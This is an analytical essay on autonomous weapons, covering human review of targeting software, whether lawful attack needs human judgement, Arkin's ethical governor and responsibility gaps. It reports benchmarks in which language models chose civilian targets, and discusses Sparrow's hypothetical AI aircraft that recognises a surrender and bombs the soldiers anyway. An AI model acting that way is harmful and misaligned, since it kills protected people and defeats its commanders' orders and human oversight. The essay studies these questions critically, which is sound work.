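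Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any attack that broke the laws of war or the unit's orders. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that no machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, which the governor would need to do before applying a rule about either. A program that forbids attacks on schools won't protect a school that its database lists as a barracks. Sharkey's objection is partly about the technology of the time, so better sensors could weaken it, but they wouldn't correct an error in the database.

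Human Rights Watch objected in *Losing Humanity* that emotions also restrain people. A soldier may hold his fire out of pity even when his orders allow him to shoot. Both sides can cite real behaviour, but nobody has reliably counted how often fear and revenge lead to killing and how often pity prevents it.

Every copy of a program also makes the same mistakes. If a program mistakes a certain tractor for a rocket launcher, all its copies will do so until somebody corrects it, whereas if a soldier panics at a checkpoint, the soldiers at the next one may stay calm. A fleet of robots could therefore make fewer mistakes on average than an army of people but more on its worst day.

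Arkin has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet a suitable standard. Even if he is right about what they could achieve, it doesn't follow that people should leave the loop. The reviewer who caught 30 errors in 100 was useful because he noticed some things that the software missed, even though he might have compiled a far worse list alone. Software could also catch people's errors, and Arkin's governor could veto attacks that people had ordered. Requiring both to agree would probably prevent more wrong attacks than relying on either, although it would also stop more right ones and take longer.

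### Measures that help people catch errors

In the research that Kahn and colleagues review, the most effective designs prompt users to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explaining the recommendation is less reliable, because explanations that are simplistic or very hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can see or use the machine's answer. An interface might impose a pause, or show the recommendation only on request. Another team found that such measures reduced overtrust when people were planning healthy meals. They may not work as well in targeting, because participants in the drone simulation had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most of those it contradicted still changed theirs.

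Warnings can also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warned participants took on less of an AI's bias when classifying tissue samples. The study also examined what people did after the AI was removed, since those who have worked with an AI can keep repeating its mistakes out of habit. A useful warning for operators would presumably be specific, such as "this system confuses bulldozers with tanks". The cadets' greater trust in well-tested advisers suggests that they would use such information.

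Other remedies respond to past accidents. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy's inquiry recommended showing altitude on the ship's large displays so that officers could see for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing. Palantir has added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and Zee News reports that they have found some anomalies. According to NDTV, several targeting experts have proposed automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. Staff could come to rely on these tools too, as some reportedly relied on Maven before Minab.

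## Whether lawful attack needs human judgement

As software improves, human review may prevent fewer errors, so the doctrine would be easier to defend if there were another reason to require human involvement. Many lawyers and philosophers find that reason in the law of war. They argue that obeying this law requires judgement, and that machines have none, however accurate they are.

Judgement here means deciding whether a general rule fits a particular case when the rule doesn't settle the matter. It differs from calculation, in which everyone who follows the fixed steps from the same figures gets the same answer. It also differs from mere choice, such as picking one of two identical missiles, where neither answer is better.

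### An ammunition store and the people next door

Suppose the enemy keeps artillery shells in a garage on the edge of a town and is firing them at a bridge that a commander's troops must cross in the morning. A family of five lives next door. The garage is a military target, so the hard question is proportionality: whether the harm she expects to the family would be excessive.

Some of her work is calculation. Her staff can estimate how far the blast will reach, how much further if the shells go off too, and how likely the family's wall is to collapse. Software can probably do this faster. But she can't determine from these figures alone whether five deaths would be excessive. Nor can she pick an answer arbitrarily, because some answers are better than others and she ought to be able to defend hers. She also has to see which facts matter, such as whether the enemy could bring in more shells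 overnight or whether her troops could cross somewhere else.

Precautions raise similar questions. Brehm (2019) explains in *Targeting people* that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. Another hour of watching might show that the family leaves for work at eight, but the troops may already be on the bridge by then. Whether the commander can reasonably wait depends on how harmful she thinks the delay would be.

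### The argument in four steps

The argument against leaving such decisions to a machine runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs judgement to comply with the rules on proportionality and precautions.
2. Nobody can reduce this judgement to rules.
3. Machines only apply rules.
4. So a machine can't attack lawfully by itself.

How much judgement an attack needs depends on the setting. On the open ocean, a captain can judge that no civilians are nearby before she sets her ship's gun to automatic, so she has no civilian harm to weigh when it fires.

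Attacks on people need much more judgement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in late 2025, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants them for personal gain, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is helping the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A camera might record the same theft either way. On a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may also look like one about to fire it. Even states disagree about what some signals mean. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

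Trying to write a rule for the garage shows why people doubt that rules could handle all this. "Do not strike an ammunition store if you expect to kill more than five civilians" would permit the attack. It would also permit an attack on a garage that held four rusty shells, so the rule needs a minimum number of shells. It would permit an attack an hour before a ceasefire, so it needs an exception for that too. And it would forbid an attack that killed six people and saved hundreds. Each correction deals with the case that prompted it but leaves others unresolved. American forces have used casualty figures of this kind, but mainly to decide how senior an officer must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful.

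The failure of a few short rules doesn't prove that a longer one would fail. Defenders of the argument turn to philosophy to support that stronger claim.

### Aristotle and Kant on applying a rule

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that general statements about how to act are true only for the most part. Acting well in particular circumstances takes what he called practical wisdom, which comes with experience. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but don't seem to have this wisdom. He thought laws were limited in the same way, because a lawgiver has to speak generally and can't foresee every case. A good judge therefore sometimes corrects the law by asking what the lawgiver would have said about the case at hand. Aristotle compared this correction to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

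Kant defined judgement in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule, and argued that rules alone can't supply this ability. Suppose a commander wants a rule for recognising excessive harm, and a lawyer tells her that harm is excessive if a reasonable commander would refuse to cause it. Now she needs a rule for recognising a reasonable commander, which will contain general terms of its own. The regress ends only when she applies some rule without consulting another. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but can't learn it from a rulebook, and that a doctor or a judge may know all the rules and still apply them badly.

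Kant's regress argument is a good one against relying on a rulebook alone, but it isn't specific to machines. People escape the regress because training lets them respond to cases without looking anything up. A program also escapes it in a simple way, since a computer can add two numbers without consulting a rule about how to apply the rules of addition. The argument doesn't establish whether a machine could ever respond to hard cases as well as a trained officer. Kant also thought that examples sharpen people's judgement, which makes it harder to use his argument against machines that learn from examples.

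### Dreyfus and Weizenbaum on computers

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought such doubts to artificial intelligence in 1965, when researchers were trying to represent human knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. He argued that skilled people don't work from rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed his instructor taught him, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the hill and couldn't write down how he does it.

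Dreyfus thought this know-how depends on a person's interests, feelings and bodily abilities. Late in his career he extended the point to machines that don't use symbols. According to Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, Dreyfus believed that such a machine would need a model of a body very much like ours, with its needs, pains and cultural background. Without these, he argued, things would not matter to it the way they matter to us. On this view, a computer might correctly count the people beside the garage and still miss why a cot in the window is important.

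Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on other grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and his own answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". He thought people should not hand certain decisions to a computer, even if it could produce an answer, because it doesn't face the human problems those decisions are about. A more capable machine could prove Dreyfus wrong, but Weizenbaum's objection would still apply to it.

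### Kalpouzos and a law that nobody can code

Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, uses Dreyfus and Weizenbaum to defend what he calls an "irreducible" law of war. The "double elevation" of his title refers to armed forces' hopes that technology will lift them above the enemy, by letting them attack from a distance, and above themselves, by replacing fallible human judgement with something more rational. He traces both hopes back well before today's AI. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the US Army's chief of staff, expected an automated battlefield within ten years.

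Kalpouzos thinks lawyers contribute to this when they ask only whether a future weapon will comply with the existing rules. That makes the law look like a technical specification that engineers may one day meet. He cites two military lawyers, Schmitt and Schauss, who wrote the main targeting rules as mathematical formulae, although they warned against reducing decisions to "mechanical deterministic calculations". Kalpouzos thinks a coded version of proportionality would be a counterfeit, because the principle combines values that people disagree about and those who apply it should take responsibility for the result. He wants legal thinking to include emotion and imagination.

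He considers a ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and doesn't call for one, but he doesn't conclude that a human in the loop is enough either. He argues that as people rely more on software, their own judgement becomes mechanical, until "it is humans who are becoming the 'killer robots'". An analyst who approves a target every fifteen seconds fits that description well.

His case is weakest where he predicts what machines will never do. He wrote in 2020 that AI had so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks and could never succeed, and he included neural networks, which in his view "mimic rather than think". If that prediction fails, he can still demand that people go on applying the law themselves, because he also argues that people should take responsibility for their own violence. That argument doesn't depend on whether judgement can be written as code.

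### Morality without a code

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made a moral version of the argument in 2015. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would still hold if sensors improved. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, sets out their argument that no weapon will ever exercise moral judgement, because a weapon could do so only if someone could codify that judgement, and nobody can.

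They rely on John McDowell, who wrote that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. They also rely on Jonathan Dancy, who denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Their argument doesn't require a view as strong as Dancy's, since even John Stuart Mill, who believed in one supreme moral principle, thought that practical rules of conduct would always need exceptions.

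Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suggest that instead of a code, judgement might require phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They don't commit to any of these, but they claim that a programmed robot could have none of them.

Danaher finds both of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's main claims too uncertain to support a conclusion about every possible machine. He points out that a machine can infer its own principles from examples, and that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. He also compares a soldier who judges well but chooses the wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that can't judge but chooses wrongly only 5% of the time. The three take this comparison seriously. They mainly reply that the weapon would still not be acting for the right reasons, but they accept that a large enough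 improvement could outweigh their objection.

### Whether machines only apply rules

*The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (St George's House, 2023) describes algorithms as procedures in which every step is precisely determined, so that nothing calls for judgement. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. The steps are precisely determined even in a modern language model, which produces its answers by adding and multiplying numbers. But nobody gave the model a rule about excessive harm. Training adjusted its numbers, often billions of them, until its output resembled the training examples.

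The argument therefore uses "rule" in two senses. If a rule is anything a computer can execute, machines do only apply rules, but nobody has shown that judgement can't take that form. A trained network is a finite list of numbers, and if one agreed with the best commanders in every case, its numbers would be a kind of code for judgement, although no one could read it. If a rule is instead a principle that someone could write down and follow, McDowell may well be right that judgement goes beyond rules, but trained networks also do more than apply rules of that kind. The argument works only if both claims are true in the same sense of "rule", and they are not clearly both true in either sense.

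Tests give some idea of how language models handle targeting questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in charge of military decisions in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three broke the rule of distinction by choosing civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The researchers did not adapt the models for military use, and newer models have since replaced them.

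*WARBENCH* (2026) scored newer models on their compliance with the law of war in 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on portable equipment, scored 31.0%. How often a model refused military requests did not predict how well it complied when it answered. The two studies set different tasks, so the higher scores in the later one don't measure progress.

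The best *WARBENCH* result is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't apply a general legal standard to a new case. It is weaker evidence that they could do so in war, because whoever wrote the scenarios had already picked out the facts worth mentioning. A model that is told a family lives next door doesn't have to work that out from the washing on the line. Aristotle and Dreyfus would both say that noticing what matters is a large part of the skill. A test of a model's answers also can't settle whether a high-scoring model understands anything.

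Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations in *WARBENCH*, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. The last two categories, nearly half of all violations, concerned prohibitions that usually require less weighing than proportionality does.

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, suggests that a learning machine might have trouble with firm prohibitions. If it learned only from examples of lawful conduct, it would learn at best a close approximation of the rule that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. It might avoid civilians in every familiar situation and then attack some when the military advantage was unusually large.

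Schieman, who teaches at West Point, accepts that machines might in principle follow the law, but he thinks people underestimate the task because they do it so easily. A computer command specifies exactly when it applies and what to do, whereas legal rules vary in kind and generality and bear on one another. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. That rule can be very strict or require little, depending on the standard of reasonableness, so a machine needs to grasp how a community uses the word "reasonable".

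### Arkin's ethical governor

Unlike a learned system, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" follows constraints that people write in advance. It is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In Arkin's design, other software plans an attack and must submit the plan to the governor before the weapon can fire.

Besides blocking unlawful attacks, the governor stops the weapon from firing unless the weapon's orders require the attack. It then searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The amount of harm it allows depends on the target's importance.

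In the garage case, somebody would have to enter in advance the military importance of an ammunition store and the civilian harm it could justify. If the limit were three civilian deaths, the governor would block an attack expected to kill five. But whoever chose that limit didn't know about the bridge, and might have chosen differently if they had. The governor only calculates whether an attack exceeds a limit that a person has already judged right for a whole class of cases, so this design doesn't refute the claim that judgement resists codification. It works best if people set strict limits and accept that the governor will sometimes block a lawful attack.

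Its advantage is that a lawyer can read the limit and object to it. A learned system might take the bridge into account even if nobody had listed bridges as relevant, but its users might not be able to find out why it approved the strike. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep a clause in the Geneva draft requiring such weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also thinks a weapon that keeps learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because its user can't foresee what it will do.

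Engineers could combine the approaches by using a governor to block a learned system's plans. This would help enforce firm prohibitions, such as a ban on striking hospitals, provided the sensors and the database identified the hospitals. It would help less with proportionality, because it is hard to specify in advance which plans the governor should block.

### A duty that the law gives to people

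The legal version of the argument is that the law addresses people, so people, not machines, must apply legal rules, regardless of what machines can do. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes this as a point of broad agreement. Some of the treaty language supports it directly. Additional Protocol I places important duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The ICRC develops the same view in its position paper. It argues that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, the law works only through what human beings decide and do. Machines may do technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's contribution is good enough for that purpose, and they remain accountable for both judgements. On this reading, a commander would still have to assess proportionality herself even if a weapon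 could assess it perfectly.

An attack can be lawful without a person approving each shot. The ICRC treats every engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. The commander must therefore assess all the strikes that might follow, wherever and whenever the weapon may operate, and take account of foreseeable changes. If she can do this, the weapon can be lawful without a human in the loop.

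She often won't be able to make this assessment. Suppose that instead of striking the garage, she sends out a munition to search for ammunition lorries for six hours. If there are forty places where a lorry might stop, and the people near each place change every hour, she has 240 situations to consider. Destroying a lorry could also bring a large military advantage before her troops cross the bridge but very little afterwards. If she restricts the munition to one empty stretch of road for twenty minutes, the assessment becomes manageable. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration follow from this reasoning.

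Brehm describes a more demanding duty, which requires attackers to be able to suspend or cancel an attack to prevent disproportionate harm to civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to weapons that nobody can recall also applies here. The ICRC also wants supervision and timely intervention, but would accept self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary".

### Whether lawful results are enough

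Other lawyers think the law requires armed forces to comply but does not prescribe how. Kalpouzos cites several of them. William Boothby warned against banning autonomous weapons for their present shortcomings, since future ones might protect civilians better than people do. Marco Sassòli argued that commanders might even have a duty to use such weapons if they were better at taking precautions. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself".

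Proportionality depends on what an attacker expects, not on what happens, so the word "results" is misleading here. If five deaths would be excessive and the commander expects five, her attack on the garage is unlawful even if the family turns out to have left. The attack may be lawful, though, if she checks carefully and reasonably expects no deaths, but it kills relatives who arrived unseen during the night. On a more careful version of the view, the law requires reasonable expectations and decisions, and relying on a well-tested machine can be reasonable. Commanders already rely on software to estimate blast damage, and the ICRC doesn't object to that.

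The two sides would disagree about a commander whose software had assessed thousands of past attacks better than any panel of officers. The software reports that the expected harm next door to the garage isn't excessive, and she approves the strike because the software is nearly always right. She has judged the software, perhaps well, but she hasn't weighed the family's lives against the bridge. The ICRC would say she hasn't made the judgement the law assigns to her. The other side would say she has done enough, and that a commander who overruled the software on a hunch might be taking unreasonable risks.

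In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller asks his critics whether they reject any comparison between human and machine compliance, or only doubt that machines would ever comply better. One of them, Bo, had called the comparison problematic "at a more conceptual level". If she means that no comparison is relevant, no test result could change her mind, and she needs an argument that isn't about performance.

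*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), another reply to Heller, argues that the law of war was designed around human capacities and limitations, so there is reason to doubt that machines fit it. This is plausible for a standard such as "feasible", which allows for what a frightened soldier can manage. But it could equally be a reason to write stricter rules for machines, which don't need to protect themselves.

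The text of the law doesn't settle whether a lawful attack needs human judgement. In 2019 the UN expert group affirmed that human judgement is "essential in order to ensure" lawful use, and in its 2023 report, which the ICRC quotes, it called control necessary "to uphold compliance". In both phrases the human role is a means of obeying the law, which fits the view that only compliance matters. The legal duties on "those who plan or decide" fit the ICRC's position better. But a person who launches an autonomous weapon also plans and decides, and both Heller and the ICRC resist describing the weapon as the one that decides.

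States could also change the law's wording. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating it. One such value is surely that similar cases should get similar treatment, and two commanders may well judge the same garage differently. If states rewrote the law to let software make the assessment, the argument that the law addresses people would no longer apply. Anyone who still objected would need to explain why the law ought to address people.

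## Whether someone must be answerable for each death

The law addresses people partly because people can answer for what they do. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can try the soldier, and the prisoner's family can find out who killed him and why. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for killings by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, and that armed forces would therefore be wrong to use one.

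Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It recognises the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps to frighten other soldiers or because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

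### Sparrow's argument step by step

1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for each death.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes its own decisions about whom to kill.
3. It would be unfair to hold its programmers responsible for those decisions.
4. It would be unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible for them.
5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
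6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He says that an army that kills people without anyone being responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical argument that courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify who committed them. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. His condition rules out only weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

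If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make decisions that its programmers did not intend and could not predict. Blaming them for those decisions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more natural candidate for responsibility. Armies hold an officer responsible for where her artillery shells land, even if they miss, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow thinks this is right for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he argues that an officer's orders influence what a truly autonomous weapon does without determining it, so the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to punish her for what it does.

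As for the machine, Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible implies that it would make sense to punish them. An army could restrain or destroy the aircraft, but he assumes that punishment must make its recipient suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine suffering. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, sending it to war in place of a soldier would still expose someone to harm.

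Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't understand them well enough to deserve full blame. An army could declare the commander responsible for whatever the weapon did. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the commander who has to answer for the deaths.

The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests, because Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still morally like artillery. A Harpy that dives on a radar beside a school has followed a rule its users chose, so the second premise is false of it. Sparrow also thought requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem, but only temporarily, because he expected armed forces to drop the requirement as battles became faster and enemies attacked the radio links. Even while the requirement is in force,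 a pilot who fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft hostile relies on a judgement he didn't make.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argued that responsibility requires control. If a man burns down his house by using a candle in the ordinary way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions for use, whether written or implicit, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user by letting the user predict what the product will do.

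A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement, because no manual can describe exactly how it will behave. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks holding the manufacturer responsible would be unjust.

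Matthias did not think society could realistically give up learning machines, so he wanted morality and law to adapt, whereas Sparrow wanted armies to give up autonomous weapons. Matthias's responsibility gap arises when people can't predict or control a machine's behaviour, while Sparrow's requires a machine that in some sense decides for itself.

### Answering for a known risk

Unpredictability alone is a weak excuse. A man who releases a tiger in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for the bites because he knew it might bite somebody. Miller (2025) applies the same reasoning to weapons. If politicians and commanders used a weapon that they knew, or should have known, would behave unpredictably, they are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result.

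Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers against him. They accept that gaps in responsibility can occur in civilian life. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in Britain, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps no one was fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings those children committed, even though they acted with partial independence.

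Kony wanted the killings, so he is easier to hold responsible than a commander whose weapon does something she never wanted. In Simpson and Müller's second example, an adult lets a learner driver drive alone. He doesn't want a crash either, but he is negligent, and he is answerable for a crash if it happens.

Military law has a similar rule, called command responsibility. A commander who ordered nothing can still be guilty in connection with her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule counts against Sparrow's fourth premise, because soldiers also make their own choices, yet their commander may have to answer for failing to restrain them.

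The rule doesn't fit machines well. It assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine that can't be guilty can't commit one. It also punishes the commander for her own failure. Suppose Sparrow's aircraft had passed every reasonable test and had always spared people who surrendered. The first time it bombs people who are surrendering, it is hard to say what the commander failed to do. But if she sends it out again the next day without finding out why it bombed them, she has failed badly.

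### Deaths that are nobody's fault

That leaves wrongful deaths caused by a well-tested weapon that people used carefully. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some of these deaths and argue that this can be tolerable. Engineers don't build a bridge to survive every possible flood. If a flood of a size expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, it may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge may have been better spent elsewhere.

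Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that morality requires of a system. If engineers build a weapon below that level, regulators fail to check it, or soldiers use it outside its limits, the people who failed are to blame for the deaths that follow. If everyone does what they should and the weapon still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller consider a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and they don't rule it out in principle.

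They require the weapon to expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as the technology allows. If soldiers would expose each of 100,000 villagers to a 1 in 1,000 risk of wrongful death, and robots would halve that risk, the expected number of deaths would fall from 100 to 50. Perhaps no one would be to blame for any of the 50, but every villager would still have a strong reason to prefer the robots. A lower total would not be enough if the people of one district faced a greater risk from robots than they would from soldiers, because they could reasonably object.

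The comparison assumes that the war stays the same. A government that can fight without losing soldiers may attack more often, or start wars it would otherwise have avoided, and then the villagers may be in more danger even if each attack is safer. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this is a serious objection and leave it open. Another difficulty is that people who use a bridge can vote for stricter standards, while the people at risk from a weapon usually live in the enemy's country. Simpson and Müller want governments to test and license these weapons, and international organisations to hold states to account, but it is uncertain whether a government would set a strict standard to protect foreigners.

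Sparrow could reply that the bombing of the surrendering soldiers is nothing like a flood, because the aircraft understood that they had surrendered and killed them anyway. Calling their deaths bad luck seems inadequate, and Simpson and Müller would agree. They hold that malfunctions can be blameless in machines whose aims people have fixed, but for more independent machines they blame the people who deployed them.

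In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argues that Sparrow's picture of the weapon is incoherent. If a weapon makes genuine decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it isn't responsible, the decisions must really belong to people. Child soldiers are a good counterexample, since a ten-year-old does decide things without bearing full responsibility. It is much less clear what it would mean for a machine to decide, beyond producing a result that nobody predicted. Sparrow leaves the nature of the machine's freedom "somewhat mysterious", although his case against blaming the commander depends on it.

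His claim about punishment is also open to question. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies to the objection that nobody, including the machine, could be punished. Courts already fine companies, which feel nothing. But a fine costs the owners money and may make the managers more careful, so the punishment still affects people. Destroying a drone might prevent another attack, but it would be odd to present that to a grieving family as justice.

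### Sharing responsibility, or volunteering for it

Miller thinks designers, manufacturers and operators who knew the risks share responsibility with the politicians and commanders. In his view, this responsibility is collective, meaning that they bear it jointly and none of them has to have caused the whole harm alone. He would still prohibit weapons that are off the loop, but would allow some with a human on the loop under strict conditions.

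Joint responsibility suits modern weapons better than a search for one culprit, but it lets everyone point to someone else. If ten people were each slightly careless, each may truthfully say that the strike would not have happened without the other nine. According to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin argues that existing law on state and individual responsibility still applies, but becomes hard to use when the relevant conduct is spread across programmers, purchasing officials, intelligence analysts, commanders and companies.

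In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a simpler solution they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. A general who had agreed to this would probably ask hard questions about the testing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make her guilty, and imprisoning her for a crime she couldn't have prevented would still be punishing an innocent person. The proposal works better for duties that don't imply guilt, such as apologising, explaining and resigning.

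### Blame, guilt and liability at Minab

Much of this dispute depends on what "responsible" means. Moral blame, criminal guilt and a state's liability have different conditions, and the American strike on the school at Minab is a useful test of all three. No autonomous weapon carried out the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

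People deserve moral blame if they did wrong without a good excuse, and carelessness can be enough. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said the strike resulted from many smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. These ranged from leaving an old database entry unchecked to demanding an overwhelming first assault. If the officials are right, a good share of the blame probably belongs to senior people who set the pace and could have foreseen that checks would be less thorough.

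Criminal guilt is much harder to establish. A war crime generally requires intent or at least recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and a prosecutor must prove this about a particular person. Ordinary carelessness isn't usually enough, although a military court may punish it as neglect of duty. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 didn't choose the target, and there is no public evidence that those who approved it knew the building was a school. One person had some of the knowledge and others performed the act, so perhaps none of them had a guilty mind.

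Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding isn't binding, and it concerns a country, not a named officer. A criminal court would also require stronger proof. It might convict a commander if, for example, a message showed that she attacked knowing that nobody had checked the targets for years.

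A state's liability doesn't depend on finding the guilty individual. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in a war and may owe compensation if they break the rules. Iran would have to show that the missiles were American and that the attack was unlawful, perhaps because the attackers hadn't taken feasible precautions. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school. In July President Trump doubted that anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there", and by late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

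States sometimes pay without accepting guilt. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, without admitting legal liability.

If an autonomous missile had picked the school at Minab from the same database, the state's liability would have been the same. So would most of the moral blame, because it concerns decisions made before the launch. No officer would have approved the target, but the people who did so at Minab apparently lacked the knowledge that would have made them guilty. Autonomy would therefore have made little difference to who could be held responsible. It makes far more difference in Sparrow's example, where a human pilot would have been a war criminal. His argument is therefore much stronger for deliberate atrocities than for the mistakes that most people worry about.

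### The moral crumple zone

An army could close a responsibility gap by putting a person in the loop and blaming him. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes civilian cases in which an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls such an arrangement a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

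One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. The stall warning stopped when the readings became so extreme that the computer rejected them as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

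American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Elish argues that the design left routine flying to the computer and gave the pilots full responsibility when the computer failed.

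In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

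These operators did make mistakes, and the Uber driver may have been watching a television programme. Elish argues that they received more blame than their control over events justified, not that they were blameless. She chose a few famous accidents and looked mainly at how the press and official reports treated them, so her cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the blame fell on the software. The operators had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

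Armed forces may also behave differently from airlines and car companies. For example, the U.S. Navy court-martialled none of the Vincennes crew. A government that doesn't want to admit a mistake has reason to protect its operators along with its machines.

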